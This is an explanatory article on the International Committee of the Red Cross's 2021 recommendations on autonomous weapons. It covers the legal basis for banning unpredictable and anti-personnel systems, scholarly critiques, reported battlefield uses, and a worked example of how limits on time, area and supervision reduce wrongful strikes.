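# The Red Cross position of May 2021 on autonomous weapons and its three recommendations

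## What the ICRC recommended and how it reached that position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that works in armed conflicts and promotes the law that governs them. On 12 May 2021 it asked governments to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets by themselves once a person has switched them on. It recommended banning those whose effects nobody can properly foresee, banning those that attack people, and restricting all the others.

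Only states can make law, but the ICRC has long helped prepare new treaties, including treaties on particular weapons. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) describes the organisation as neutral, impartial and independent, and bases its mandate on the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the core treaties that protect the victims of war. Jakob Kellenberger, the ICRC's president in 2011, described two tracks in the law of weapons in a speech that appears in Kellenberger and Spoerri (2012), *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies*. The first consists of general rules for every weapon, and the second of agreements on specific weapons, from the exploding bullets that states renounced at St Petersburg in 1868 to anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The 2021 recommendations belong to the second track, but much of the argument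 for them comes from the general rules.

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2016 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles and agreed to work towards further recommendations. The ICRC takes part as an observer.

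### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and the CCW states confirmed in 2019 that it covers autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the rules most relevant to these weapons.

The principle of distinction requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship or a tank generally meets that definition by its nature. A hotel meets it while troops are living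 there, and may no longer meet it when they leave.

Soldiers are also protected once they are hors de combat ("out of the fight") through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. Their status can change within seconds, and the signs of it are not standardised. France and Belgium, for instance, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Attackers must judge this beforehand, based on what they can reasonably foresee. The rule of precautions also requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to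 call off an attack, even one already under way, if it turns out to be aimed at the wrong target or likely to do excessive harm.

A weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. Customary law, which binds all states whatever treaties they have signed, bans such weapons. The test is the weapon's normal or expected use. A separate rule bans indiscriminate attacks, which a commander can commit even with a lawful weapon. The ICRC gives the example of someone who activates a weapon set to strike troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it.

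All these duties fall on people. A soldier with a rifle can judge the target at the moment of firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge, when activating it, every strike that might follow across the whole area and time in which it is active.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC's position paper (2021) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC's one test is whether a person chooses the specific target. A person still launches or activates the weapon, but it then fires when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a generalised set of readings such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signature. The user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

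A ship's missile defence in automatic mode is autonomous by this test. The Dutch Goalkeeper and the American Phalanx are guns that use radar to detect an incoming missile, calculate its path and shoot it down. An officer turns the system on, watches it and may be able to switch it off, but nobody chooses the particular missile to shoot down. Supervision makes such a weapon safer, but it still meets the definition. Some of these systems have been in service since the 1980s, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of a meeting of experts, counted at least 30 states that owned weapons of this type.

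A landmine is also crudely autonomous, because the victim's weight sets it off and the soldier who lays it does not choose who the victim will be. In 2021 the ICRC wrote only that mines "have also been described as" crude autonomous weapons, but by 2026 it was itself calling them rudimentary autonomous weapons. A mine that a soldier detonates by command falls outside the definition, because the soldier chooses the moment and the victim.

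A remotely fired sentry gun falls just short of being autonomous. Sentry Tech, an Israeli gun station, detects and identifies people with its sensors and alerts an operator in a distant control room, who decides whether to shoot. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no user who let such guns fire by themselves, but manufacturers were already offering versions that could. Switching a remotely fired gun to firing by itself would take "a software upgrade or even just a change of doctrine", so whether the gun is autonomous depends on the mode in which its owner runs it.

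A missile locked onto a ship that its operator chose is also not autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance, because its computing only serves to reach that ship. If the operator instead fires at an area of sea and the missile's sensors select one of the ships there, the missile is autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar matching its stored signatures, is autonomous for the same reason.

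The ICRC's definition does not depend on whether a weapon uses artificial intelligence, and it is broader than the definitions many governments use. According to a speaker at the ICRC's first expert meeting, whose talk is summarized in ICRC (2014), US policy at the time classed munitions that fly to a place and then search for targets such as tanks as "semi-autonomous" because a person had selected the target group. The ICRC counts such weapons as autonomous because nobody selected the individual tank.

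### From first concern to detailed proposals, 2011 to 2020

The ICRC initially used a different definition. It made its first public statements about autonomous weapons in autumn 2011, in Kellenberger's September speech at San Remo and then in a report for an international Red Cross conference. In the report, the ICRC (2011) reserved the word "autonomous" for a weapon that could learn or adapt to its surroundings, and noted that no such weapon yet existed. It classed sentry guns, sensor-fused munitions (shells that search for a vehicle as they fall) and certain anti-vehicle mines as "automated". The ICRC worried about a future machine that would have to apply the law itself, which it called a "monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible".

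By 2021 the ICRC had dropped that framing and held that responsibility for complying with the law always lies with a weapon's users, not the weapon. In 2011 it had also allowed that a robot might in theory behave more cautiously than a soldier, because it would not be driven by anger or the loss of friends. Ten years later it rejected the comparison between robots and soldiers. It argued instead for comparing people who use weapons on targets they choose with people who use weapons on targets they do not specifically choose.

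The ICRC changed its definition for the first expert meeting, held in Geneva in March 2014 with 21 states and 13 independent experts. It now defined autonomous weapons by their "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets, which included weapons that armies already had. Some participants thought the existing law was sufficient, while others wanted an explicit ban or a new legal requirement of "meaningful human control". That June, in *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a notice on its blog, the ICRC urged states to carry out legal reviews of new weapons and stressed that it was "not at this time joining calls for a moratorium or ban".

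From 2015, the ICRC asked states to agree on international limits for autonomous weapons, but it did not yet specify them. It based the request on international humanitarian law and on "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, a provision of the Geneva Conventions that keeps those standards in force alongside the written rules.

A second expert meeting, attended by 20 states and 14 experts, followed at Versoix, near Geneva, in March 2016. Its aim was to examine the autonomous weapons that armies already use, find out what keeps them acceptable, and base limits on the findings. One speaker described the land-based version of Phalanx, which defends military bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its computer uses constant updates on civilian flight paths to work out where it may fire, its bullets destroy themselves if they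 miss, and a commander can stop it at any time. The speaker said nobody had reported any collateral damage in eleven years. Another speaker put the success rate of Israel's Iron Dome at almost 90 per cent but mentioned cases in which it had mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. Most of the weapons discussed had a narrow task, attacked objects and not people, worked in fairly simple surroundings, and ran on their own for short periods or under supervision. Software that learns during use had no such record. Several participants doubted that anyone could predict what it would do, and one found it hard to see how a weapon that used it could pass a legal review.

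Some participants at Versoix objected that the ICRC's definition was too broad for regulation because it covered weapons that states considered lawful. The ICRC replied that it was using the definition only to make sure the discussion included every relevant weapon, not to establish a prohibition. Five years later, a proposal that included two prohibitions began with nearly the same definition. The objection was a strong one, and it helps to explain how that proposal was structured. The definition included ship defences, so the ICRC could hardly ask for a ban on every weapon that met it. It had to say which autonomous weapons were unacceptable and what should happen to the others.

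Much of the reasoning behind the ICRC's 2021 position came from three reports published between 2018 and 2020. The first, published in April 2018, covered ethics. It raised concerns about the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the diffusion of moral responsibility and the loss of human dignity, and concluded that these concerns could go as far as "perhaps precluding the development and use of anti-personnel autonomous weapon systems". The ICRC dropped the "perhaps" in its 2021 position, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

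A technical report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), followed, presenting the GGE with the findings of a round table that the ICRC held in June 2018. According to the report, supervision is useful only if the operator understands the situation, has time to react and has a working means to intervene. The ICRC later drew on the same research to argue that when people cannot follow how a machine learning system gets from input to output, they cannot predict what it will strike or explain a strike afterwards.

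The ICRC wrote the third report, of June 2020, with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a research body on arms and conflict. Its subject was what human control means in practice. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, summarised it in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. The report divides control into three kinds:

- control over the weapon's own settings, such as the type of target, the area and time of operation, and a way to deactivate it;
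- control over the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping them out;
- control through the interaction of human and machine, so that users can supervise the weapon, step in, and understand how it works.

Users need some combination of the three kinds of control. Defina added that the user must exercise the main control during the specific attack, and that human input at the design stage cannot replace it. The 2021 paper turns the three kinds into four kinds of limit, because the ICRC split the first into limits on types of target and limits on duration, area and scale.

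### The recommendations of May 2021

The ICRC had set out most of the substance of its recommendations by the summer of 2020. By its own account, however, it had left open whether the limits should be binding law, policy standards or shared practices. In 2021 it declared itself "convinced" that they should be law. The timing fitted the CCW's five-yearly review conference, due at the end of that year, and the ICRC also pointed to growing agreement among states and to the speed of military development.

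Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, announced the change at an online briefing, in a speech published as *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. He told his listeners, many of them diplomats, that the recommendations covered both the form and the substance of limits. His main example was a weapon meant for soldiers' transport vehicles. Civilian buses of a similar shape set it off, and it starts striking buses across a wide area and its user cannot stop it. He cited exploding bullets and blinding lasers as weapons that states had dealt with preventively. He said the recommendations would leave armies free to use digital technology in other ways, such as making weapons more precise, and that it was up to states to decide whether to adopt new rules and what to put in them.

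The ICRC sent out a two-part paper straight after the briefing. The first part, about two pages long, contains the ICRC's position, with its concerns and three recommendations. The second is a background paper that covers the diplomatic history, the weapons in use and those expected in future, and the case for each recommendation.

1. Unpredictable autonomous weapons "should be expressly ruled out, notably because of their indiscriminate effects". A prohibition would best achieve this, covering weapons whose design or manner of use means that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
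2. The use of autonomous weapons "to target human beings should be ruled out", on ethical grounds and to uphold the rules that protect civilians and combatants hors de combat. This too would "best be achieved" through a prohibition, on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons".
3. States should regulate the design and use of all remaining autonomous weapons through a combination of limits on targets, on duration, area and scale, and on situations of use, together with requirements for human supervision and intervention.

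The wording of the recommendations seems deliberate. The first two say what should be "ruled out" and that this would be "best achieved" through a prohibition, so a government could accept the result and still argue about the means. Only the first uses the word "expressly". The ICRC believes that existing law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and a treaty would state openly which autonomous weapons those are. The second aims to rule out use against people, but its proposed prohibition would also cover weapons designed for that purpose and not yet used. The third is the least specific, introducing its limits with "including" and "such as", which leaves states to fill in the details. The ICRC has since hardened its language, and in 2026 it wrote that a new instrument "must prohibit" both kinds of weapon covered by the first two recommendations.

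Maurer gave two reasons why existing law was not enough. New rules were needed "to clarify how existing rules of international law constrain these weapons", and to supplement the law, including where it does not resolve ethical concerns. Clarification matters most for unpredictable weapons. States broadly agree that the law bans indiscriminate weapons, but they differ on what that means for a given autonomous system, and a treaty would establish a common reading. Supplementing the law matters most for weapons that target people. On legal grounds, the ICRC said only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which their use would not carry a significant risk of violations. It did not claim that the law already forbids them all, so it relied on ethical arguments to support prohibiting them.

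## Deciding whether a weapon falls under either prohibition

States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must review each new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer who followed the ICRC's recommendations would also ask whether people can foresee what the weapon will do and whether it targets people. The ICRC proposed treaty wording for both bans in its March 2024 submission to the UN and explained the legal reasoning more fully in an October 2025 paper.

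### Unpredictable weapons

The argument for the first ban starts from the customary rule against indiscriminate weapons. The user of an autonomous weapon can aim it only by choosing what it will react to, and where and when it will be active. Users who cannot foresee what will trigger a strike therefore cannot direct the weapon at a military objective. They also cannot limit its effects, because the next strike might hit a tank or an ambulance. In its legal paper the ICRC calls this "tantamount to blind firing". A weapon that behaves this way in normal use is indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC had also said in 2021 that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for a strike that nobody could explain.

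A reviewer needs evidence on each point where an autonomous weapon can fail. The target profile may fit non-military objects, the sensor may misread what is in front of it, the software may trigger a strike in error, or the munition may miss.

The 2024 draft wording would forbid states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use an autonomous weapon unless its user can predict and limit its effects and can also "understand, predict and explain" how it will function in normal use, above all what will trigger it. The 2021 recommendation mentioned only effects, and the addition matters for machine learning. Suppose an image-recognition system picks out armoured vehicles correctly in 98 of 100 trials. Its user can predict how often it will be wrong, but perhaps not what it will hit when it is, because nobody can say which features of an image lead it to fire. A manufacturer could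 argue that the test results were enough under the 2021 wording, but that would be much harder under the 2024 wording.

Some weapons are unpredictable by design. The ICRC is most concerned about opaque machine learning, whose workings neither the reviewer nor the user can trace. Software that keeps learning after activation is worse, because it changes the weapon after the reviewer has approved it. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat the review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, which is hardly possible during an attack. Drones in a complex swarm may together behave in ways that nobody programmed. A commander would have only probabilities to rely on, and the ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that this is enough to direct an attack.

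Gunners also work with probabilities, since no two shells land in quite the same place. But shells scatter around a point the gunner chose, while a recognition error can send a strike to a different kind of object on the other side of the area. The ICRC's argument depends on this difference, although the ICRC does not state it in its paper. The ICRC also writes only that such systems would "likely" be indiscriminate, so machine learning does not by itself put a weapon under the ban.

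Other weapons become unpredictable only because of how people use them. A sensor that works by day may fail at night or in bad weather, and an enemy may put out decoys. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs, where a commander has to know whether a bomb steers by GPS or by laser, because the enemy can fake a GPS signal and smoke can block a laser. Anyone who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing what else in the area could set it off carries out an indiscriminate attack, even if the same weapon would be lawful on the open sea.

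If a weapon's design is at fault, no state should build it, but if the fault lies in how it is used, only that attack is unlawful and the commander is responsible. The draft covers both cases in a single sentence. This is a little awkward, since a reviewer cannot reject a weapon merely because a commander might use it in the wrong place. In practice the reviewer would approve it with conditions, such as use only at sea.

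### Is the first ban redundant or too vague?

The ICRC accepts that the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, which may make a treaty banning them again seem pointless. It answers that a treaty would give states a common reading of the rule. This answer is fair but incomplete, because a government that reads the old rule narrowly could read the new one narrowly too. The ban therefore adds something only if it is more precise than the rule it restates.

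This makes the word "sufficiently" in the 2021 recommendation a more serious problem. The ICRC cannot just delete it, because without a qualifier the ban would cover a warship's missile defences. All autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, as the ICRC acknowledged at the time, because the user never knows the exact target.

The ICRC says users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", a phrase used in both the 2024 submission and the legal paper. On its own, the phrase is still vague because it gives no error rate, and two honest reviewers could disagree about the same test data. But the law of armed conflict relies on such standards throughout. For example, a commander deciding whether civilian harm would be "excessive" has no numerical threshold either.

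The ICRC's list of what the user must understand is more useful. It covers how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, and what effects to expect in the circumstances, including the risk of error or malfunction. If the manufacturer cannot state what is in the target profile, the weapon fails this test wherever the threshold lies. A loitering munition that reacts only to stored radar signatures would probably pass, at least in its design. The hard cases are weapons with well-tested but opaque image recognition, where the wording still leaves much to the reviewer's judgement.

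### Weapons that target people

The second ban, as drafted in 2024, covers any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, whether by design or through the way it is used. This wording follows the treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ban also covers any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" people, which would presumably include a drone that homes in on a soldier's phone or uniform. Even a weapon that never made a mistake would fall under this ban, so the ICRC needs reasons beyond those it gave for the first one. It makes an ethical argument and a legal argument.

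The ethical objection is to how the killing comes about, whatever the result, so better sensors would not remove it. In the ICRC's view, only people have moral agency, however sophisticated the weapon. A person who decides to kill can deliberate and is responsible for the choice, and may hold back even when the law would permit the shot. When an autonomous weapon kills, nobody has deliberated about the individual who dies. The ICRC argues that this takes agency from the attacker and dignity from the victim, whose life a machine has reduced to sensor data.

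Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, made a similar case in its 2019 policy note *Targeting People*. It also raised the concern that an army trying to make such a weapon safe might clear civilians from an area before activating it there. Anyone who stayed would in effect have to prove that they were not a target, even though the law requires the attacker to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

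The ICRC argues that a person's legal protection depends on context and can change within seconds. It gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, which to a sensor could look much like a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy line for help, and the law protects them in each case. The ICRC's other example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same scene whatever the motive, but the law protects the thief from attack only if the theft is for personal gain. A thief who means to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities and is a lawful target while the theft lasts.

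Nobody can write a target profile that captures every way of surrendering, being wounded or joining the fighting. A commander's judgement at launch may also be out of date by the time of the strike. This second problem would shrink if the weapon could detect what had changed, so the legal argument depends heavily on the first.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller disputes that point in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Heller argues that the legal test is what people do, not what they are thinking. Soldiers are protected once they clearly express an intention to surrender, and there are a limited number of recognised ways to do that: raising the hands, waving a white flag, or, at sea, lowering the ship's flag. Spotting these signals is a recognition task, like spotting a uniform. Heller cites a Chinese company whose software sorted photographs of consumer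 goods into a thousand categories with about 95 per cent accuracy, roughly the human level.

Heller's point about surrender is stronger than his evidence for it. Clothes in a product photograph are in plain view, while a soldier may be hiding in a trench, and the categories of clothing do not vary between armies as the meaning of a white flag does. He has a better argument about civilians who join the fighting. He quotes the ICRC's 2009 guidance, which bases direct participation on the objective purpose of an act, not a person's state of mind. That is hard to reconcile with the example of a thief whose status seems to depend on motive. The example still works if it is based on the objective purpose of the theft, because that purpose depends on where the weapons are going, which a camera at the gate cannot show. Heller also concedes that intent sometimes matters. If children are playing with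 realistic toy guns and their mother shouts nothing to reveal that it is a game, a human soldier would understand the scene better than a machine.

The legal paper of 2025 added an argument missing from the 2021 position. The law forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. The ICRC reasons that a commander who sends out weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness, particularly in swarms or in large numbers, can expect them to strike people who are already out of the fight. Depending on the circumstances, that may amount to denying quarter. The argument concerns what the commander knew beforehand rather than the machine's mistakes, so it is harder to dismiss as a technical problem. However, it does not support a ban on every anti-personnel autonomous weapon, because it would not apply to one that reliably held its fire when a soldier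 surrendered or lay wounded.

### The landmine precedent and the crewed tank

The ICRC's main precedent is the anti-personnel mine. States first tried restrictions, in a 1980 protocol to the CCW and a stricter version in 1996, which required measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active. Most states decided this was not enough, and in 1997 they adopted a treaty that banned mines designed to be set off by a person but did not ban anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC points to the same pattern in other treaties, such as the ban on blinding lasers, which did not stop armies from developing lasers for use against equipment.

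The mine ban shows that states can treat weapons that people trigger differently from weapons that objects trigger, and that they have done so when precautions failed. It is weaker evidence that autonomous weapons should be treated like the banned mines. A pressure mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, but the dispute about autonomous weapons is partly over whether they could. States also had a long record of civilian casualties from mines when they banned them.

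An autonomous weapon that attacks a crewed tank is aimed at a vehicle but can also kill the people inside, as an anti-vehicle mine does. The 2021 wording, which would ban weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", could be read to cover such a weapon. The 2024 draft suggests otherwise, because the target profile represents a tank, and the legal paper refers to weapons that target humans "directly". The paper also lists tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships as military objectives by nature, the only type of target that the ICRC would still allow. An autonomous weapon that targets crewed tanks therefore falls outside the ban.

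The legal argument supports this result reasonably well, because a tank generally remains a lawful target from launch to strike, while a soldier on foot may surrender in between. The ethical argument supports it much less well, since the tank's crew die by the same machine process as the infantry beside them. The ICRC acknowledges in its 2021 paper that people who object to machines deciding who lives or dies do not always make clear whether they mean all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. In a footnote, it quotes its joint report with SIPRI, which said that similar concerns could arise over "inhabited military targets". The ICRC treated the difference as one of degree, calling the concerns "most acute" for weapons that target people directly. This dividing line is workable, and probably the only one that many armies would consider,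 but the ethical premise alone would lead to a different one.

### Whether machines might comply better than people

Heller argues more broadly that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does not panic. Real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased, and he expects machines to eventually follow the law better than they do. If that happened, he argues, the only remaining objection would be ethical, and accepting it would mean keeping the weapons off the battlefield even if they saved civilian lives. He thinks this position cannot be refuted because people either accept its premises or don't.

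Heller also denies that the dignity objection is special to autonomous weapons. He argues that the people under a B-52 at 25,000 feet are as faceless to its crew as any target is to a machine, and that the same is true of most victims of "signature strikes", in which drone operators attack unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern. But in both examples a person still chooses the target, and Article 36 notes that in signature strikes people intervene before and during every use of force. Heller's other example is the British Brimstone missile, which can seek out a tank by its radar signature. When nobody has picked the individual tank, the missile would itself count as autonomous under the ICRC's definition. His comparison weakens the claim about dignity more than the claim about agency, since a bomber crew may show its victims no more recognition than a machine would, but it does decide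 to attack them.

In 2021, the ICRC replied to the general argument by saying that the proper comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using other weapons. It argued that autonomous weapons add to whatever difficulty people already have in foreseeing the effects of their attacks.

The reply is right about who has to obey the law. Heller agrees that these weapons do not decide anything and only carry out rules that people have set. But correcting the comparison does not settle its result. Someone firing a rifle at a chosen target may shoot a civilian out of fear, and someone launching an autonomous weapon may hit fewer civilians despite knowing less in advance. The ICRC shows that the person launching the autonomous weapon has less information when deciding. It offers no data to show that this loss outweighs the errors of frightened soldiers, and Heller has no battlefield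 data for the opposite view. For now the burden of proof seems to lie with those who want to field the weapons, because the law requires people to be presumed civilians in case of doubt. If there were good evidence that autonomous weapons improved compliance, the legal argument for the second ban would weaken considerably, and the ICRC would have to rely on the ethical argument.

### Use against people so far

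In May 2021 the ICRC wrote that it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines. Two months earlier, a UN panel of experts on Libya had reported attacks on retreating forces by drones and by autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which could strike without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a person by itself, or that anyone died that way. Its report therefore does not disprove the ICRC's statement, but it gave the ICRC reason to be more cautious than it was in the 2021 paper. The ICRC cites the panel in its later legal paper, but only in a footnote on military trends such as the growth of offensive autonomous weapons.

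A more direct claim came in June 2026, when New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian test, two years earlier, of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Its source, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said the test had killed Russian soldiers. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* put the number of drones at ten, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) placed the test near the town of Chasiv Yar.

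A drone that worked as he described would plainly fall under the second ban, and using it would come close to denying quarter. It is also a useful test of the first ban, because its user could predict very well that it would strike everything but could not limit its effects as the law requires. But the evidence is thin. It comes from a manufacturer with a product to promote, the drones sent back no video, and his company has not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal added the words "if confirmed".

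The evidence is more solid for a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and believe they can prove that artificial intelligence chose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that they found an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software. Yildirim (2026) wrote in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that the drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded. If its software was looking for the tanks, its target was an object, and the ban on anti-personnel weapons would not have covered the drone despite the three deaths. Whether the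 first ban would have covered it depends on how well its users could foresee what it would strike, which the unencrypted software does not establish.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the ICRC's October 2025 statement that armies use autonomous weapons "against objects rather than persons" was already out of date. The ICRC had argued that a ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed anti-personnel versions, as they did with blinding lasers. A ban agreed now might have to work more like the ban on mines, weapons that some military powers are still unwilling to give up before their potential adversaries do.

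## Setting limits on the autonomous weapons that remain allowed

An autonomous weapon that neither ban covers can still hit the wrong target. Suppose a commander activates one against vehicles on a road that only the enemy army is using that morning. By noon the army has left and civilians are driving there again, but the weapon is still active. It could then strike a civilian vehicle because the commander's judgement, which was right at activation, no longer holds.

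The ICRC based its third recommendation mainly on the risk that circumstances will change. A change can invalidate the user's judgement that the objects in the area are military objectives, or that the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. The risk is greater when the operation is longer, the area is larger, and there are more strikes and more movement nearby. The user may also not notice the change in time to stop the attack.

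### Judging every strike in advance

The 2021 paper described the risk but did not state exactly what the user had to do about it. The ICRC's legal paper of October 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, gave the rule that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" over the whole area and active period will be lawful, whatever triggers them.

The rule depends on what counts as one attack when a single launch leads to several strikes, and lawyers disagree about that. The ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack that begins at activation. It reasons that only people can make the legal assessment, and the weapon no longer needs a person after activation. It also cites the 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

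If the whole operation counted as one attack, a commander could use the value of several strikes to justify the harm from a pointless one. The ICRC allows a strike to be judged as part of a wider attack only where the strikes serve a common aim. For example, an army that sends loitering munitions against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system may judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. Otherwise, each strike needs its own military advantage that justifies the expected harm.

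Nobody could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because no commander can rule out every mistaken strike. The ICRC softens it by asking users to account for changes that are "reasonably foreseeable". It adds that users can do even this only under strict constraints that limit what could happen. A commander could think through what might happen while a weapon operates for an hour over an empty stretch of sea, but could hardly do so for a week over a province.

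### The four kinds of limit

The ICRC based its limits on what it said armies were already doing. Its 2021 account describes that practice broadly, using terms such as "generally" and "the majority", and gives no figures.

**Targets.** Armies generally used autonomous weapons against projectiles, military radars, warships and similar objects. The ICRC proposed limiting the weapons to such objects, which are military objectives by nature, because their legal status is relatively stable. A bridge that enemy troops are about to cross is a military objective only because of what the enemy intends, which cannot be written into a target profile. For objects that normally serve civilians, Additional Protocol I also requires the attacker to presume civilian use in case of doubt.

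Military objectives by nature are usually easier to recognise as well. The ICRC compares a weapon that searches for the signature of a type of submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that searches for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, when fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind of truck. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the risk of hitting a protected object as "significantly lower" for military objectives by nature, which still leaves room for mistakes.

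**Duration, area and scale.** Most autonomous weapons ran in autonomous mode only for short periods, and many stayed in one place. A short period leaves less time for circumstances to change, and the user can know a small area well enough to predict what will happen there. Limiting the number of strikes reduces the damage if the user has misjudged the situation. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent. The ICRC notes that the convention exempts a weapon from its ban only if the weapon carries fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to engage a single target object, and meets further conditions.

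**Situations of use.** Armies mostly used these weapons where there were no civilians, or kept civilians out with barriers, warning signs and exclusion zones. The ICRC mentions the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, fenced military compounds and closed airspace. Where an autonomous weapon is active, civilians may be harmed because their vehicles trigger a strike or because they are near a genuine target. Better recognition software would reduce only the first danger.

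**Supervision.** Almost all autonomous weapons had an operator who watched in real time and could override or deactivate them. The U.S. government's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), a statement to that year's talks, supports this account for the U.S. military. American policy then allowed forces to use human-supervised autonomous weapons without higher-level approval to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but not to select people as targets. Of the four limits, only supervision allows an operator to correct a mistake after activation. The other three make supervision easier, since an operator can follow events in a small, empty area far better than in a large, busy one.

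### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the limits combine. A weapon aimed at army trucks wrongly matches 0.5 per cent of civilian trucks, and 200 civilian trucks pass through its area each hour. It strikes everything it matches. In six hours 1,200 civilian trucks pass, so the expected number of wrongful strikes is

1,200 × 0.005 = 6.

Now the commander activates the same weapon for half an hour over a tenth of the area, with a tenth of the traffic. Only ten civilian trucks pass, and the expected number is

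10 × 0.005 = 0.05,

or about one wrongful strike in every twenty such missions. The software is no better than before. The weapon is active for a twelfth of the time and meets a tenth of the traffic, which together make the expected number 120 times smaller.

A cap on strikes works differently, because it reduces the number of wrongful strikes but not their share of the total. Suppose 18 army trucks also pass during the six hours and the weapon recognises them all. Without a cap it makes about 24 strikes, six of them wrongful. With a cap of two strikes, the expected number of wrongful strikes falls to about 0.5, which is still a quarter of the total. If the army sends no trucks that day, both strikes will almost certainly hit civilians.

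If the commander switches to a weapon that reacts only to military radar signals, civilian trucks no longer trigger it. The weapon might still mistake a civilian radar for a military one, or kill people near a real target. The switch helps more because radar signals are distinctive than because of the target's legal category. A purpose-built army truck is presumably also a military objective by nature, but it can look much like a civilian truck. The limit on targets therefore protects civilians from recognition errors less well for some types of military object than for others.

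If a supervising operator saw each match before the weapon fired and caught four out of five mistakes, the six wrongful strikes would fall to 1.2 and the 0.05 to 0.01. If the weapon fires too quickly for that, the operator can switch it off only after noticing that it has already made a wrongful strike.

Existing law forbids the six-hour mission because the commander can expect it to hit civilians. The half-hour mission is harder to judge. The ICRC wants users to be "reasonably certain" at launch that the attack will be lawful, but it does not say whether a one-in-twenty chance of hitting a civilian truck is low enough. Its strictest wording would allow the mission only if the army closed the road, because ten civilian trucks pass through the area.

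### How the wording changed

The ICRC moved away from the loose "such as" wording of 2021. In a later statement on the expert group's work, it said that general categories like these needed more detail to have any real effect. It made its own proposals more specific in March 2024 and again in late 2025.

| Limit | 2021 | 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | "such as" military objectives by nature | "only" military objectives by nature | "only" military objectives by nature |
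| Duration, area and scale | Limits on all three | Limits on time and place, and on the number of engagements | Limits on all three, including the number of engagements |
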